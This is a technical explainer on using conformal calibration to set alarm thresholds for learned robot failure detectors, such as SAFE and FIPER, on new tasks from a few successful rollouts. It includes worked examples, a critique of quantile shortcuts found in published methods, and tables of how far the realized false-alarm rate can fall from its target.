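# Recalibrating a robot failure detector's threshold on a new task from a few rollouts

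## What a failure threshold is and why a new task needs its own

A learned robot policy is a program that turns camera and joint-sensor readings into motor commands. It learns to do this from recorded demonstrations instead of following hand-written rules. The most general policies at present are vision-language-action models (VLAs). A VLA takes camera images, a plain-language instruction and the current state of the arm, and outputs a short run of movements. The robot carries out some of them, then the model takes in new images and plans the next run. Because the instruction is in plain language, an operator can give a VLA a task it was never trained on, but it will often fail. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) cites evaluations in which success rates reach 80–90% on familiar tasks and drop to 30–60% on unfamiliar ones.

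A runtime failure detector is a program, much smaller than the policy, that runs alongside it. One attempt at a task is called a rollout, or episode, and somebody labels it a success or a failure when it ends. At each step of the rollout, the detector outputs a failure score, a number that is higher when failure looks more likely. When the score crosses a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, and the robot stops or a person takes over. The threshold may be constant or vary over the rollout. Somebody has to choose it after the detector is trained, and a threshold that worked on earlier tasks is often wrong for a new one.

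### SAFE, an example detector

SAFE, the detector that Gu and colleagues built, takes as input the VLA's internal state rather than the camera images themselves. This state is a long vector of numbers from the network's final layer, just before it is turned into an action. In plots from one simulated benchmark, the vectors from failing rollouts landed in a common region, a "failure zone", even when the rollouts came from different tasks. This suggested that a detector trained on a handful of tasks might work on others. On a real robot arm, however, the same kind of plot showed no clear separation between successes and failures.

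The detector comes in two versions. One is a small recurrent network, with memory of earlier steps, that outputs a score between 0 and 1. The other is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a plain network without memory, that gives each step a value between 0 and 1 and adds up the values, so its score never falls. Both versions learn from both successful and failed rollouts. Training pushes the score up at every step of a failed rollout and down at every step of a successful one, so each rollout needs only one label, and nobody has to mark when things went wrong. Scoring a step takes less than a millisecond.

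To test SAFE on new tasks, Gu and colleagues divided their tasks into seen and unseen. They designed 13 tasks for a Franka arm, including closing a drawer, pressing a button and unfolding a cloth, and collected 30 successful and 30 failed rollouts of each. They then picked three tasks at random and kept them out of training. In the simulated suite LIBERO-10, they also held out three of the ten tasks at random, trained on 60% of the rollouts of the other seven, and kept the remaining 40% for tuning and calibration. They set the threshold using the successful rollouts in that 40%. They used no data from the unseen tasks to train the score or set the threshold, so the test is strict. An operator who has even a few rollouts of the new task is better placed to set the threshold.

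### False alarms, detections and why successes set the threshold

The detector raises an alarm if the failure score exceeds the threshold at any step. With a constant threshold, whether a rollout triggers an alarm depends only on its peak score, the highest failure score it reaches. The false-alarm rate (false-positive rate in the literature) is the share of successful rollouts on which the detector raises an alarm, and the detection rate (true-positive rate) is the share of failed rollouts on which it does. An alarm on a rollout that would have succeeded counts as false even if the robot looked clumsy at the time. Lowering the threshold can raise either rate but never reduce it.

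The chance that an alarm is genuine depends on how often the robot fails, as well as on the detector's false-alarm and detection rates. If a detector flags 10% of successes and 60% of failures, 86% of its alarms are genuine when the robot fails half the time, but only 24% are genuine when it fails once in twenty attempts.

The operator first chooses a target false-alarm rate α, the largest share of successful rollouts that the detector may flag, say 10%. A fixed threshold's realized false-alarm rate is the share of all future successful rollouts that it would flag, which cannot be observed exactly. The aim is to use the available rollouts to choose a threshold that keeps this rate at or below α.

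Most detectors are calibrated on successful rollouts alone, mainly because the false-alarm rate is the share of successful rollouts that the detector flags, so failures carry no information about it. Failures are also hard to sample representatively. A robot can miss its grasp, pick up the wrong object, freeze or run out of time, and the mix changes from one setting to the next. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models via Calibrated Latent Probing*, sorted failures into ten kinds and found that missed grasps made up 57% of them on their real robot and 9% in one of their simulated benchmarks. A detection rate measured on one mix may not hold for another. Some tasks also yield hardly any failures. Gu and colleagues dropped one simulated task, picking up a Coke can, because the policy succeeded at it 98% of the time.

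A threshold set on successes gives no guarantee about missed failures. Podolinsky and colleagues object to this because a missed failure can injure someone, while a false alarm usually only wastes time. They calibrate for both error rates at once, which requires labelled failures as well as successes, and the time at which each failure began.

### The rank of a new success

If the robot, scene and instruction stay the same, an operator's n successful rollouts of a task (the calibration successes) and the next successful rollout are exchangeable, meaning that their joint distribution does not depend on their order. If there are no ties, the new rollout's peak score is therefore equally likely to have any of the n + 1 ranks when all the peak scores are ordered from lowest to highest.

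Conformal calibration uses this fact to set the threshold. With 19 calibration successes, a new success has one chance in 20 of scoring higher than all of them. If the operator sets the threshold at the highest of the 19 peak scores, the next success therefore has a 5% chance of causing a false alarm. This holds whatever the shape of the score distribution, even if the detector is poor. But the 5% is an average over all the sets of 19 successes the operator might have collected, so the threshold from any one set can have a higher or lower false-alarm rate.

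A change of task breaks exchangeability, and a change of conditions within one task can also break it. *SAFECAST* (Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues, 2026) lists clutter, distractor objects, lighting and reworded instructions among the shifts that can make a threshold unreliable when all its calibration rollouts came from the original setting. If an operator collects 20 successes on a tidy bench and then moves the robot to a busy kitchen, the work in the kitchen counts as a new task for calibration.

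A threshold is also unreliable if it is calibrated on rollouts used to train the detector. The detector tends to give low scores to successes it trained on, so those scores are a poor guide to how new successes will score. Gu and colleagues kept their calibration rollouts out of training but used them to choose the detector's settings, which is a milder form of the same problem. Fresh rollouts of a new task avoid this problem as long as nobody tunes the detector on them first.

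### What happens to an old threshold on a new task

The false-alarm rate on new tasks can be well above its target. In 14 simulated runs, Podolinsky and colleagues set a target of 20% and got an average of 19.2% on fresh episodes of the old tasks and 37.2% on unseen tasks. Gu and colleagues found an error in the same direction with SAFE. They plotted the share of successful unseen-task episodes that passed without an alarm against the target share, over a range of targets. On two of their five benchmarks the curves stayed close to the target, and on the other three they fell below it, which means too many false alarms. None of the other detectors they compared stayed close to the target on all five either. The plots come from a single random split of the tasks, so they are better evidence for the direction of the error than for its size.

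Gu and colleagues attribute the gap to a difference between the score distributions of old and new tasks. One plausible source is task length. The MLP version of SAFE adds up a value at every step, and the 13 real-robot tasks ran for 200 to 500 steps. A successful rollout of a long task could therefore peak higher than a failed rollout of a short one just because its sum has more terms, and a constant threshold doesn't correct for this. Unfamiliar objects may have a similar effect by moving the VLA's internal state away from anything in the detector's training data.

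The old threshold can also be too high, if successes on the new task score lower than successes on the old tasks did. The detector then misses failures that a lower threshold would have caught. This error is harder to notice because an operator who counts false alarms will see few of them.

The obvious remedy is to collect successful rollouts of the new task and recalculate the threshold from them. Successes are scarce, though, because every rollout takes robot time and someone must reset the scene and judge the result. At a success rate of 30–60%, collecting 20 successes would take about 33 to 67 attempts. Published calibration sets are therefore small. Podolinsky and colleagues recorded 399 rollouts over eight real-robot tasks, of which 254 failed, which works out to about 18 successes per task. Even after pooling seven tasks, they had only 12 to 14 successes for calibration in each run,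 because they used the rest for training and testing. Rajaprakash and colleagues had 14 and 19 calibration successes from the original setting for their two real-robot policies, and 42 and 45 in simulation. One of their policies produced no successes in preliminary trials until they trained it further on 20 demonstrations. For a single new task, one can realistically expect roughly 5 to 50 successes.

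### A wrong threshold and a broken ranking

A detector may go wrong on a new task in two ways, and recalibration can repair only one of them, a threshold fault. Suppose that on the old tasks, scores peaked between 0.1 and 0.4 in successful rollouts and between 0.6 and 0.9 in failed ones, so a threshold of 0.5 separated them. On a new task, successes peak between 0.5 and 0.7 and failures between 0.8 and 0.95. The old threshold now flags nearly every success, but every failure still peaks higher than every success, so moving the threshold to 0.75 restores perfect detection.

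Suppose instead that on the new task, the peak scores of successes and failures have the same distribution, between 0.3 and 0.8. Recalibration will still bring the false alarm rate down to 10%, but the detector will then catch only 10% of failures, no better than an alarm that goes off at random. The score no longer ranks failures above successes, and changing a constant threshold can't fix that because it doesn't change the order of the peak scores. The detector needs a better score, which usually means retraining it or giving it different inputs.

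In *Temporal Difference Calibration in Sequential Tasks*, Francis-Meretzki, Mutti and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish calibration from accuracy. They call a predictor calibrated when its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. A model that always outputs the average success rate is perfectly calibrated, they point out, but it can't tell one rollout from another.

Ranking is usually measured by ROC-AUC, the probability, given here in per cent, that a randomly chosen failure has a higher score than a randomly chosen success. A value of 100 means perfect ranking, and 50 means ranking no better than chance. On the real robot, the MLP version of SAFE scored 86.8 on seen tasks and 64.2 on unseen ones. Francis-Meretzki and colleagues retested it on the same robot data over 21 different splits of the tasks and obtained 79.2 on seen tasks and 63.9 on unseen ones. For the recurrent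 version, they obtained 70.9 and 56.7. If we assume that the peak scores of successes and failures follow bell curves of equal width, we can calculate that, at a false-alarm rate of 10%, an ROC-AUC of 86.8 corresponds to a detection rate of about 62%, and one of 64.2 to about 22%. Changing the threshold cannot recover this loss because it does not change the ranking.

However, ranking does not always get worse on unseen tasks. With the VLA π0 on LIBERO-10, the MLP version scored 73.5 on seen tasks and 73.3 on unseen ones, yet this was one of the three benchmarks where false alarms exceeded the target. The problem there seems to be mainly the threshold, though the unseen score varied by about 12 points between splits.

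Some of the drop in ROC-AUC on the real robot may be a threshold problem. If several unseen tasks are pooled and one task's scores are all higher than another's, successes on the high-scoring task will outrank failures on the low-scoring one. The pooled ROC-AUC then drops even if the ranking within each task is perfect, and a separate threshold for each task would fix this. Gu and colleagues report one figure for all the unseen tasks together, so it is unclear how much of the drop comes from score differences between tasks.

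An operator cannot tell which fault is present from successes alone, because testing the ranking also requires failures from the new task. The 33 to 67 attempts that yield 20 successes also yield 13 to 47 failures, so no extra attempts are needed. Comparing the peak scores of the two groups gives a rough first check on whether recalibrating for the new task is worthwhile.

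## Computing a threshold from a handful of successful rollouts

An operator can compute a threshold in five steps if they have n successful rollouts of the new task and some reason to think that the detector still ranks failures above successes on that task.

1. Freeze the detector, including its weights, its settings and any smoothing of the score.
2. Run it on the n calibration successes and note the peak score of each.
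3. Sort the peak scores from lowest to highest.
4. Choose the target rate α and compute k = ⌈(n + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number.
5. Set the threshold at the k-th smallest peak score, and raise an alarm when the failure score goes above it.

Counting from the top is often quicker. The k-th smallest of n scores is also the m-th highest, where m is α(n + 1) rounded down. With 19 successes and a target of 10%, α(n + 1) is 2, so the threshold is the second-highest peak score.

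The peak scores must cover the same period that the detector will cover in use. If the detector keeps scoring while the robot stands idle for a few seconds after finishing the task, the calibration should include those seconds.

### Why the average rate stays within the target

Recall that the peak score of the next success is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to n + 1, if the rollouts are exchangeable and there are no ties. It causes a false alarm only if it lies above the k-th smallest calibration score, and then its rank is k + 1 or higher. There are n + 1 − k such ranks, so the chance of a false alarm is

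(n + 1 − k) / (n + 1) = 1 − k / (n + 1).

Because k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), this chance is at most α. Rounding up adds less than 1 to k, so the chance is also above α − 1/(n + 1), which limits how conservative the rule can be. Ties between scores can only lower the chance, as long as the alarm requires a score strictly above the threshold.

This chance is still an average over calibration sets, so the threshold from any one set can have a false-alarm rate well above α.

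### The fewest successes a target allows

The rule works only if k is no larger than n, the number of scores. The condition (n + 1)(1 − α) ≤ n rearranges to n ≥ 1/α − 1, so a target of 20% needs at least 4 successes, 10% needs 9, 5% needs 19 and 1% needs 99. With fewer, only an infinite threshold keeps the guarantee, and the detector then never raises an alarm. Five successes, for instance, cannot support any target below 1/6, or about 17%. A calibration script should stop with an error when there are too few successes, because returning the highest score without warning would hide the fact that the guarantee doesn't hold.

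Because the threshold's rank must be a whole number, the average false-alarm rate changes in steps. At a target of 10%, the threshold is the highest peak score for every n from 9 to 18, and the average rate falls from 10% to 5.3% as n grows. At n = 19, the threshold drops to the second-highest score and the average rate returns to 10%. An operator with 14 successes gets a rate of 6.7%. They can accept this lower rate, collect five more successes, or raise the target to 2/15 (13.3%) and use the second-highest score.

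### An example with ten scores

Suppose ten successful rollouts of a new task have these peak scores, already sorted:

0.12, 0.18, 0.21, 0.25, 0.29, 0.33, 0.36, 0.41, 0.47, 0.74.

At α = 0.1, k is 11 × 0.9 = 9.9 rounded up, so the threshold is the tenth score, 0.74. A new success has an average chance of 1/11, or 9.1%, of exceeding it. At α = 0.2, k is 8.8 rounded up, so the threshold is the ninth score, 0.47, and the average chance is 2/11, or 18.2%. At α = 0.05, k is 11, but there are only ten scores, so no threshold exists.

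A single rollout determines the threshold at α = 0.1. If the operator had stopped after the other nine, k would be 9 and the threshold would be 0.47. Both thresholds have the same target and an equally valid guarantee, but only the lower one would catch a failure whose score peaks at 0.6. At α = 0.2, removing that rollout only lowers the threshold from 0.47 to 0.41.

A rollout in which the robot fumbled its grasp and then recovered still belongs in the calibration set, because future successes will include fumbles too. If an operator always drops the highest of ten scores and applies the 10% rule to the other nine, the threshold is the second-highest of the ten, and the average false-alarm rate is 18.2%. Collecting rollouts until the threshold looks low enough has a similar effect. An exclusion is harmless only if the operator makes it without looking at the scores and applies the same rule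 to future rollouts. For example, a team may decide to count slow, jerky completions as failures, but it must then do so in both calibration and use. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that some of the poor-quality successes seen under unfamiliar conditions should perhaps count as failures.

### Thresholds that vary over the rollout

The failure score varies over the course of a successful rollout. It may be low while the arm crosses free space and higher while the gripper touches an object, so a constant threshold high enough for the contact phase leaves a wide margin everywhere else. A functional band leaves a smaller margin because its threshold follows the usual course of the score. Xu and colleagues use one in FAIL-Detect, a detector trained only on successful demonstrations. The following steps construct the band, with the rank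 rule inserted at the fifth step.

1. Split the n successes at random into a group A and a group B.
2. Average the score curves of group A, step by step, to get a mean curve.
3. From group A again, compute a spread for each step, a measure of how far successful rollouts stray from the mean there.
4. For each rollout in group B, subtract the mean curve from its score curve, divide by the spread, and keep the largest value over the whole rollout. Each rollout is now a single number, its largest deviation.
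5. Sort these numbers and take the k-th smallest, with k = ⌈(n_B + 1)(1 − α)⌉, where n_B is the size of group B. Call it h.
6. Set the threshold at each step to the mean plus h times the spread.

If the mean is 0.20 and the spread 0.10 at some step, and h is 1.8, the threshold there is 0.38.

The proof for peak scores also works for largest deviations. The mean curve and the spread depend only on group A, so the same calculation reduces each rollout in group B and each new successful rollout to one number, and the ranks of those numbers are uniform as before. A constant threshold is the special case in which the mean curve is zero and the spread is one, so it requires no group A.

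Papers measure the spread differently. Xu and colleagues used a constant spread for folding a towel on a real robot, so the band is the mean curve raised by a fixed amount. For wiping up a spill, they used the largest distance from the mean at each step among group A, after leaving out its most extreme rollouts. The deviation formula in their appendix subtracts the score from the mean, which would measure dips. This is probably a misprint, since an upper threshold depends on how far scores rise above the mean. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) measures distance in both directions, so an unusually low score in a calibration rollout also widens the band and makes the detector slower to raise an alarm than it needs to be.

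The band needs more successes than a constant threshold, because only group B counts towards the minimum. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) puts about 30% of its successes in group A and 70% in group B. With 20 successes, that split leaves 14 for the quantile, so the lowest possible target is 1/15, or 6.7%. A constant threshold could use all 20, which is enough for a 5% target. With the same split, the band needs about 13 successes for a 10% target and 27 or 28 for 5%.

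Xu and colleagues had to work close to these limits on the real robot. They tested a crumpled towel with a spatula beside it, and a green cleaning towel where training had only white and grey ones. When they calibrated on the new setting, they had 4 successes for the mean and 13 for the width with the crumpled towel, and 4 and 10 with the green one. Group B could therefore support targets down to 7.1% and 9.1%. Recalibrating still seems to have been worth it, because most detectors did worse on the robot with a band from the original setting, and some flagged every successful rollout. It is hard to tell whether the new bands met their targets, since the 20 test rollouts in each setting included only 12 and 6 successes. A single false alarm moves the measured rate by 8 or 17 points.

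With only four rollouts in group A, the mean curve is rough. The guarantee still holds, but the deviations tend to be larger and the band wider, so the detector may miss failures or detect them late. The curves need not come from the new task. The proof only requires that the operator fix them before looking at group B, so if the mean curve came from earlier tasks, every successful rollout on the new task could be used to compute the quantile.

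*Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (Park, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of band with a detector that learns which moments of a failed rollout mark the failure from training labels that give only the outcome. They claim the bound on false alarms for new successes that are exchangeable with the calibration ones. Their targets of 15%, 20% and 25% need only 6, 4 and 3 rollouts in group B. Liu and colleagues list Foresight among the other detectors that calibrate whole trajectories. Foresight is a concurrent detector that uses a model of how the scene will change under the robot's actions.

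### Rollouts of different lengths

A constant threshold needs only the peak score from each rollout, so successful rollouts can differ in length, with one taking 200 steps and another 350. A band needs a value from every rollout at every step. In Römer and colleagues' chair-pushing task, episodes averaged 8 planning steps and the longest ran to 22, so few of the ten calibration rollouts can have had their own scores near step 22.

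Liu and colleagues try three ways of aligning rollouts. In absolute time, they extend each shorter rollout to match the length of the longest one by repeating its last score. If a new rollout runs even longer, the last threshold still applies. With the rank rule, this preserves the guarantee because the repeated scores can only increase a calibration rollout's largest deviation, so they can make the threshold too high but never too low.

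To normalize time, Liu and colleagues stretch or shrink every calibration rollout to the same 100 positions between start and finish. The mean curve then averages scores from the same phase, such as the grasp, even if some rollouts were slower. At runtime, nobody knows how long an ongoing rollout will last, so they assume it will take the average length of the calibration successes, and hold the last threshold if it takes longer. This is sensible, but it breaks the rank argument, because deviations are calculated using true lengths for the calibration rollouts and a guessed length for the new one. A slow success can reach its grasp when the threshold in use is already the one for the calmer phase after it.

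The operator can fix this by taking the reference length from group A alone and using it to set the time scale for the group B rollouts, exactly as the detector would during live use. The rank argument then applies again.

The third method divides normalized time into ten stages with one threshold each, and has the same clock problem.

Even a well-aligned band relies on successful rollouts unfolding in roughly the same order. Römer and colleagues give the example of a robot that grasps an object only on the second attempt, which delays everything after it. They suggest that a constant threshold may work better for tasks that can be done in several orders or at different speeds.

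### Constant thresholds, bands and pointwise quantiles compared

A simpler time-varying threshold is the 1 − α quantile of the calibration scores at each step. About a share α of successful rollouts cross this pointwise threshold at a given step, but a rollout counts as a false alarm if it crosses at any point. If a rollout had ten independent stretches, each with a 10% chance of crossing, about 65% of successful rollouts would trigger a false alarm. Scores at neighbouring steps are closely related, so the true rate is lower, but it can still be far above α.

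Römer and colleagues compare all three kinds of threshold in FIPER, a detector with two scores. One measures how unfamiliar the camera images are, and the other measures how much the policy's sampled actions differ. Each score is a sum over recent steps, and the detector raises an alarm only when both sums exceed their thresholds. Their proposition that the false-alarm rate on new successes is at most the target covers the constant threshold and the band, but they state that it does not cover their time-varying threshold. The main text defines the time-varying threshold as a pointwise quantile and the appendix defines it as the mean plus a multiple of the standard deviation, but neither definition accounts for the score having repeated chances to cross the threshold.

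Over five tasks, averaged over targets from 1% to 10%, the constant threshold flagged 13% of successes and caught 59% of failures. The band flagged 16% and caught 72%, and the time-varying threshold flagged 35% and caught 91%. The authors prefer the time-varying threshold because it also raises alarms much earlier, after 30% of the maximum episode length on average, compared with 45% or 47% for the other two. The extra false alarms may be acceptable where they do little harm, but the detector then has no false-alarm guarantee.

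Even the two thresholds that the proposition covers exceeded their targets. Römer and colleagues attribute this to many of the test rollouts coming from altered scenes, unlike the calibration rollouts. They also suspect that the calibration sets were too small and that training and calibrating on the same rollouts did harm.

The experiments had only ten successful rollouts for each real-robot task. The theorem for the constant threshold uses the corrected rank, which with ten successes exists for only one of the ten targets, 10%. Even a 9% target needs 11 successes. At the other nine targets the threshold would be infinite, so a detector would never raise an alarm. Yet three rival detectors with constant thresholds had an average detection rate of 100% across all ten targets in the chair-pushing task. The experiments must therefore have used some finite substitute, such as the plain quantile,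 and the theorem gives no guarantee for that.

Xu and colleagues describe a case where a band clearly helps. An earlier detector, STAC, adds up a measure of disagreement between successive action plans, so its score only rises, and a constant threshold tends to catch failures late. They replaced that threshold with a band in eight simulated settings, and alarms came earlier in all eight. In one setting, where successful rollouts took 151 steps on average, the mean alarm moved from step 352 to step 119. Accuracy improved in five settings and fell in three.

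Liu and colleagues ran the broadest comparison of time-varying thresholds. They combined each of their three ways of aligning time with two kinds of threshold, band and pointwise, and applied the six variants to the same image-based detector. The table gives results for two policies, OpenVLA and π0, on LIBERO-10. Time-weighted accuracy is the average of the share of successful rollouts not flagged and a detection rate that gives less credit for later alarms. Alarm time is a fraction of the rollout, and a missed failure counts as 1.

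| Time axis | Threshold | OpenVLA, accuracy | OpenVLA, alarm time | π0, accuracy | π0, alarm time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalized | Band | 0.671 | 0.450 | 0.750 | 0.466 |
| Normalized | Pointwise | 0.574 | 0.147 | 0.703 | 0.318 |
| Absolute | Band | 0.535 | 0.685 | 0.690 | 0.532 |
| Absolute | Pointwise | 0.486 | 0.203 | 0.711 | 0.299 |
| Ten stages | Band | 0.495 | 0.982 | 0.633 | 0.704 |
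| Ten stages | Pointwise | 0.522 | 0.784 | 0.657 | 0.488 |

A detector that never raises an alarm would score 0.5 on this measure. With OpenVLA, two of the six variants scored slightly lower than that, although all six used the same underlying detector scores. The band in normalized time did best for both policies, but in the ten-stage version the pointwise threshold beat the band for both. Liu and colleagues conclude that the best variant depends on how a detector's scores develop over time, and they choose it separately for most of the detectors they compare. They choose it on a validation split and then fit the final threshold on other successes, so the choice doesn't bias the calibration.

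### Detectors with two scores

FIPER raises an alarm only when both scores cross their thresholds. This preserves the guarantee, because if each threshold has a false-alarm rate of at most α, the combined rule does too. However, the combined rule may be much more conservative than α requires.

ReAP combines the image-based detector with a predictor that estimates the risk of the robot's next action, and it raises an alarm if either score crosses its threshold. Liu and colleagues point out that the two false-alarm rates can add up, so if each threshold is set for a rate of α, the combined rate is guaranteed only to be at most 2α. In one of their runs with a target of 15%, the detector used alone flagged 14 of 75 successful OpenVLA rollouts, the predictor used alone flagged 13, and the two together flagged 21, or 28%.

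An operator who wants a 10% false-alarm rate overall from such a detector can calibrate each score at 5%, but this raises the minimum from 9 successes to 19. Merging the scores first keeps the minimum at 9. To do this, the operator divides each score by a constant fixed beforehand, takes the larger of the two results at every step, and applies the rank rule once to the peak of that merged score.

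### Shortcuts that break the guarantee

The most common shortcut is to take the plain 1 − α quantile and leave out the + 1. With ten scores and a 10% target, the plain quantile is the ninth score, 0.47 in the example, and the average false-alarm rate is 18.2%. Statistics software that interpolates between scores would return 0.497, still far below the correct 0.74. The average rate gets closer to the target as n grows, falling to 14.3% with 20 successes, 11.8% with 50 and 10.9% with 100. The error was therefore negligible in the larger of Xu and colleagues' simulations, which had more than 500 rollouts in group B, but it is substantial with the 10 and 13 they had on the robot. The plain quantile also returns a threshold when the target is impossible to meet. With ten scores and α = 0.05, it returns the highest score, which gives an average false-alarm rate of 9.1%.

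Xu and colleagues describe using the plain quantile to set the width of their band, as do Römer and colleagues, though both groups claim a finite-sample guarantee. Liu and colleagues also use the plain quantile, but they say that their band has no such guarantee. Their procedure does include the + 1 when deciding which extreme rollouts to leave out of the spread, but the guarantee does not depend on that step. Anyone reusing these methods on a few rollouts can add the + 1 to the band's quantile by changing one line of code.

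A second shortcut when successes are scarce is to skip the split and compute both the mean curve and the quantile from all the rollouts. Each rollout then shifts the mean towards itself, so its deviation is smaller than a new rollout's would be. In the simplest case, with a single time step and ten rollouts, the deviations of new rollouts are about 11% wider than those of the calibration rollouts. The adaptive spread increases this mismatch. If the spread at each step is the largest distance from the mean among the same rollouts, none of them can have a deviation above 1, however erratic the task, but a new rollout can exceed 1 at any step. Xu et al., Liu et al. and Römer et al. all split their data to avoid this.

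Römer and colleagues do, however, reuse rollouts in another way, by training the network behind their image score on the same successes that set its threshold. They acknowledge that the proposition holds rigorously only if the two sets are separate, but report that sharing them worked well. The results from their two real-robot tasks only weakly support this. With the time-varying threshold, the detector flagged 30% of successes in the task of folding a rope into a pretzel and 7% in chair-pushing, but each test set contained only 10 to 13 successes.

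Choosing α by test accuracy is a subtler mistake. Xu and colleagues varied α between 0.01 and 0.2 for one of their scores in eight simulated settings, and the best value ranged from one end to the other. In one setting accuracy rose from 0.33 to 0.58 as α increased, and in another it fell from 0.90 to 0.79. They recommend choosing α by how serious a false alarm would be, which the operator can decide before seeing any scores. Suppose an operator tries 10% and 20% on the ten scores, finds that a threshold of 0.47 catches more failures than 0.74, and keeps 0.47 but still reports a 10% false alarm rate. The true average rate is 18.2%. An operator who compares thresholds this way should report the largest α they tried, here 20%. Every threshold they could pick is at least as high as the one for that α, so the 20% guarantee holds whichever they choose.

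A similar problem arises when researchers choose the type of threshold based on results. For each detector, Römer and colleagues chose the threshold type and time-window length that gave the best time-weighted accuracy across all tasks, apparently on the same rollouts whose results they report. This makes the reported accuracy somewhat optimistic. The Römer, Liu and Park teams also all average their results over several targets, which makes it hard to check whether any single target was met.

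Finally, an operator may want to avoid relying on one random split by repeating the split many times and averaging the thresholds. The guarantee for each threshold does not carry over to their average. For example, the highest of seven scores drawn at random from the ten is a valid constant threshold for a 12.5% target. Over all possible draws, these thresholds average 0.65, which falls between the two highest scores and corresponds to no rank, so the proof does not apply to it. In general, a few unusually low thresholds can pull the average down.

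It is safer to use a vote, where the detector raises an alarm only when a rollout crosses at least half of the thresholds. The false-alarm rate is then at most 2α on average, because a new success crosses at most a share α of the thresholds on average and so can cross half of them at most 2α of the time. Calibrating each split at α/2 brings the bound back to α, but roughly doubles the number of successes that group B needs. A constant threshold needs no split. With fewer than about 13 successes and a 10% target, it is the only one of these options that keeps the guarantee without using curves from elsewhere.

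## How far the realized false-alarm rate can lie from the target

The rank rule keeps the false-alarm rate within the target only on average across calibration sets, and an operator collects only one set. With nine calibration successes and a 10% target, the threshold has a 39% chance of flagging more than 10% of future successes and a 13% chance of flagging more than 20%. These chances depend only on n and the threshold's rank, so an operator can calculate them before collecting any rollouts.

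### The distribution of the realized rate

A successful rollout's tail share is the share of all future successes that will peak higher than it did. A success with the median peak score has a tail share of 50%. If peak scores vary continuously, the tail share of a randomly chosen success is uniform between 0 and 1, because 3% of successes have a tail share below 3%, half have one below 50%, and so on. The tail shares of the n calibration successes are therefore n independent uniform draws, whatever the shape of the score distribution.

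If the threshold equals one rollout's peak score, the detector flags exactly the successes that peak higher. The realized false-alarm rate is then the fraction of all successes that peak higher, which is that rollout's tail share. The conformal threshold is the m-th highest of the n calibration peak scores, where m = n + 1 − k. Higher scores have smaller tail shares, so the realized rate is the m-th smallest of the n tail shares, which are uniform draws between 0 and 1.

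The m-th smallest draw exceeds a value x only if fewer than m of the draws fall at or below x. Each draw does so with probability x, which gives a binomial sum:

P(realized rate > x) = Σ C(n, i) xⁱ (1 − x)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed over i from 0 to m − 1,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from n. The distribution with these tail probabilities is the Beta distribution with parameters n + 1 − k and k. Its mean μ is m/(n + 1), the average false-alarm rate of the rank rule, and its standard deviation is √(μ(1 − μ)/(n + 2)). When the threshold is the highest score, the sum has a single term, (1 − x)ⁿ.

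Vovk (2012), in *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors*, derived the binomial form for conformal prediction and traced the Beta form to the theory of tolerance regions, which Wilks and Tukey developed in the 1940s. *Distribution-Free Finite-Sample Guarantees and Split Conformal Prediction* (2022) also makes the connection to Wilks. The textbook *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) gives a full proof for independent data and shows that if scores can tie, the Beta figures become upper limits on the chance of exceeding a given rate. It also gives a simpler bound, exp(−2nΔ²), on the chance of exceeding the target by Δ or more. That bound is too loose for small calibration sets. For nine successes and an excess of 10 percentage points, the bound is 84%, but the true chance is 13%.

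The next table gives values calculated from the Beta law for a 10% target.

| Calibration successes (n) | Threshold | Mean rate | Standard deviation | 5th to 95th percentile | Chance above 10% | Chance above 20% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | highest score | 10% | 9.0 points | 0.6–28.3% | 38.7% | 13.4% |
| 19 | 2nd highest | 10% | 6.5 points | 1.9–22.6% | 42.0% | 8.3% |
| 49 | 5th highest | 10% | 4.2 points | 4.1–17.7% | 45.0% | 2.1% |
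| 99 | 10th highest | 10% | 3.0 points | 5.6–15.3% | 46.4% | 0.3% |

With nine successful rollouts for recalibration, the realized false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from under 1% to 28%. For a robot that completes 50 successful rollouts a day, that range runs from one false alarm every three or four days to 14 a day.

*Conformal Prediction via Transported Beta Laws* (Ramos, Graziadei and Cabezas, 2026) covers a case between two rows of the table. With 30 calibration points and the same target, the error rate has about a 15% chance of exceeding 15% and a 4% chance of exceeding 20%. *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) suggests about 1,000 calibration points for most purposes, which typically keeps the realized rate between 8% and 12%. That is good advice for image classification, but collecting 1,000 successful rollouts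 of one new robot task is impractical.

### Why four calibration sets in ten exceed the target

In the table, the chance that the realized rate exceeds the target rises slightly with more data, from 39% to 46%, and is about 49% at 999 successes. This follows from where the rule puts the threshold, which in these cases makes the mean realized rate equal to the target. More data narrows the distribution around that mean, so any excess tends to be smaller, but close to half of the distribution still lies above the target.

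At small n, the chance that the realized false-alarm rate exceeds the target is below one half because the distribution is skewed. The rate can rise far above the target but cannot fall below zero, so a few very bad calibration sets offset, in the average, many that give rates slightly below the target. With nine successful rollouts, the mean rate is 10% and the median is 7.4%.

Between the rows of the table, the chance that the false-alarm rate exceeds 10% does fall. It drops from 39% at n = 9 to 15% at n = 18, while the threshold stays at the highest score, then jumps to 42% at n = 19, when the threshold moves down to the second-highest score. An operator with 18 successes who collects one more and recalculates will therefore get a lower threshold, which catches more failures but is nearly three times as likely to exceed the target. To make that rare, the operator has to set the threshold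 higher than the conformal rule does.

The average is more useful to someone who sets many thresholds. If a company calibrates 100 tasks separately, with nine successes each, the false-alarm rate averaged over the tasks should be close to 10%. About 39 of the tasks will still have a rate above 10%, including about 13 with a rate above 20%.

The same limit applies to STAC, a detector that adds up disagreement between successive action plans. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (Agia, 2026) presents it as a way of catching erratic behaviour. Podolinsky and colleagues describe its threshold as the rank rule applied to peak scores. Its bound on false alarms is therefore marginal, meaning that it holds for a new success on average over calibration sets. The false-alarm rate of any single STAC threshold can exceed the bound as often as the table indicates.

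### The law applied to ten scores

In the earlier example with ten peak scores, the threshold for a 10% target was the highest score, 0.74. Under the law, the realized rate of a threshold chosen this way has a 35% chance of exceeding 10%, an 11% chance of exceeding 20%, and a 5% chance of exceeding 26%.

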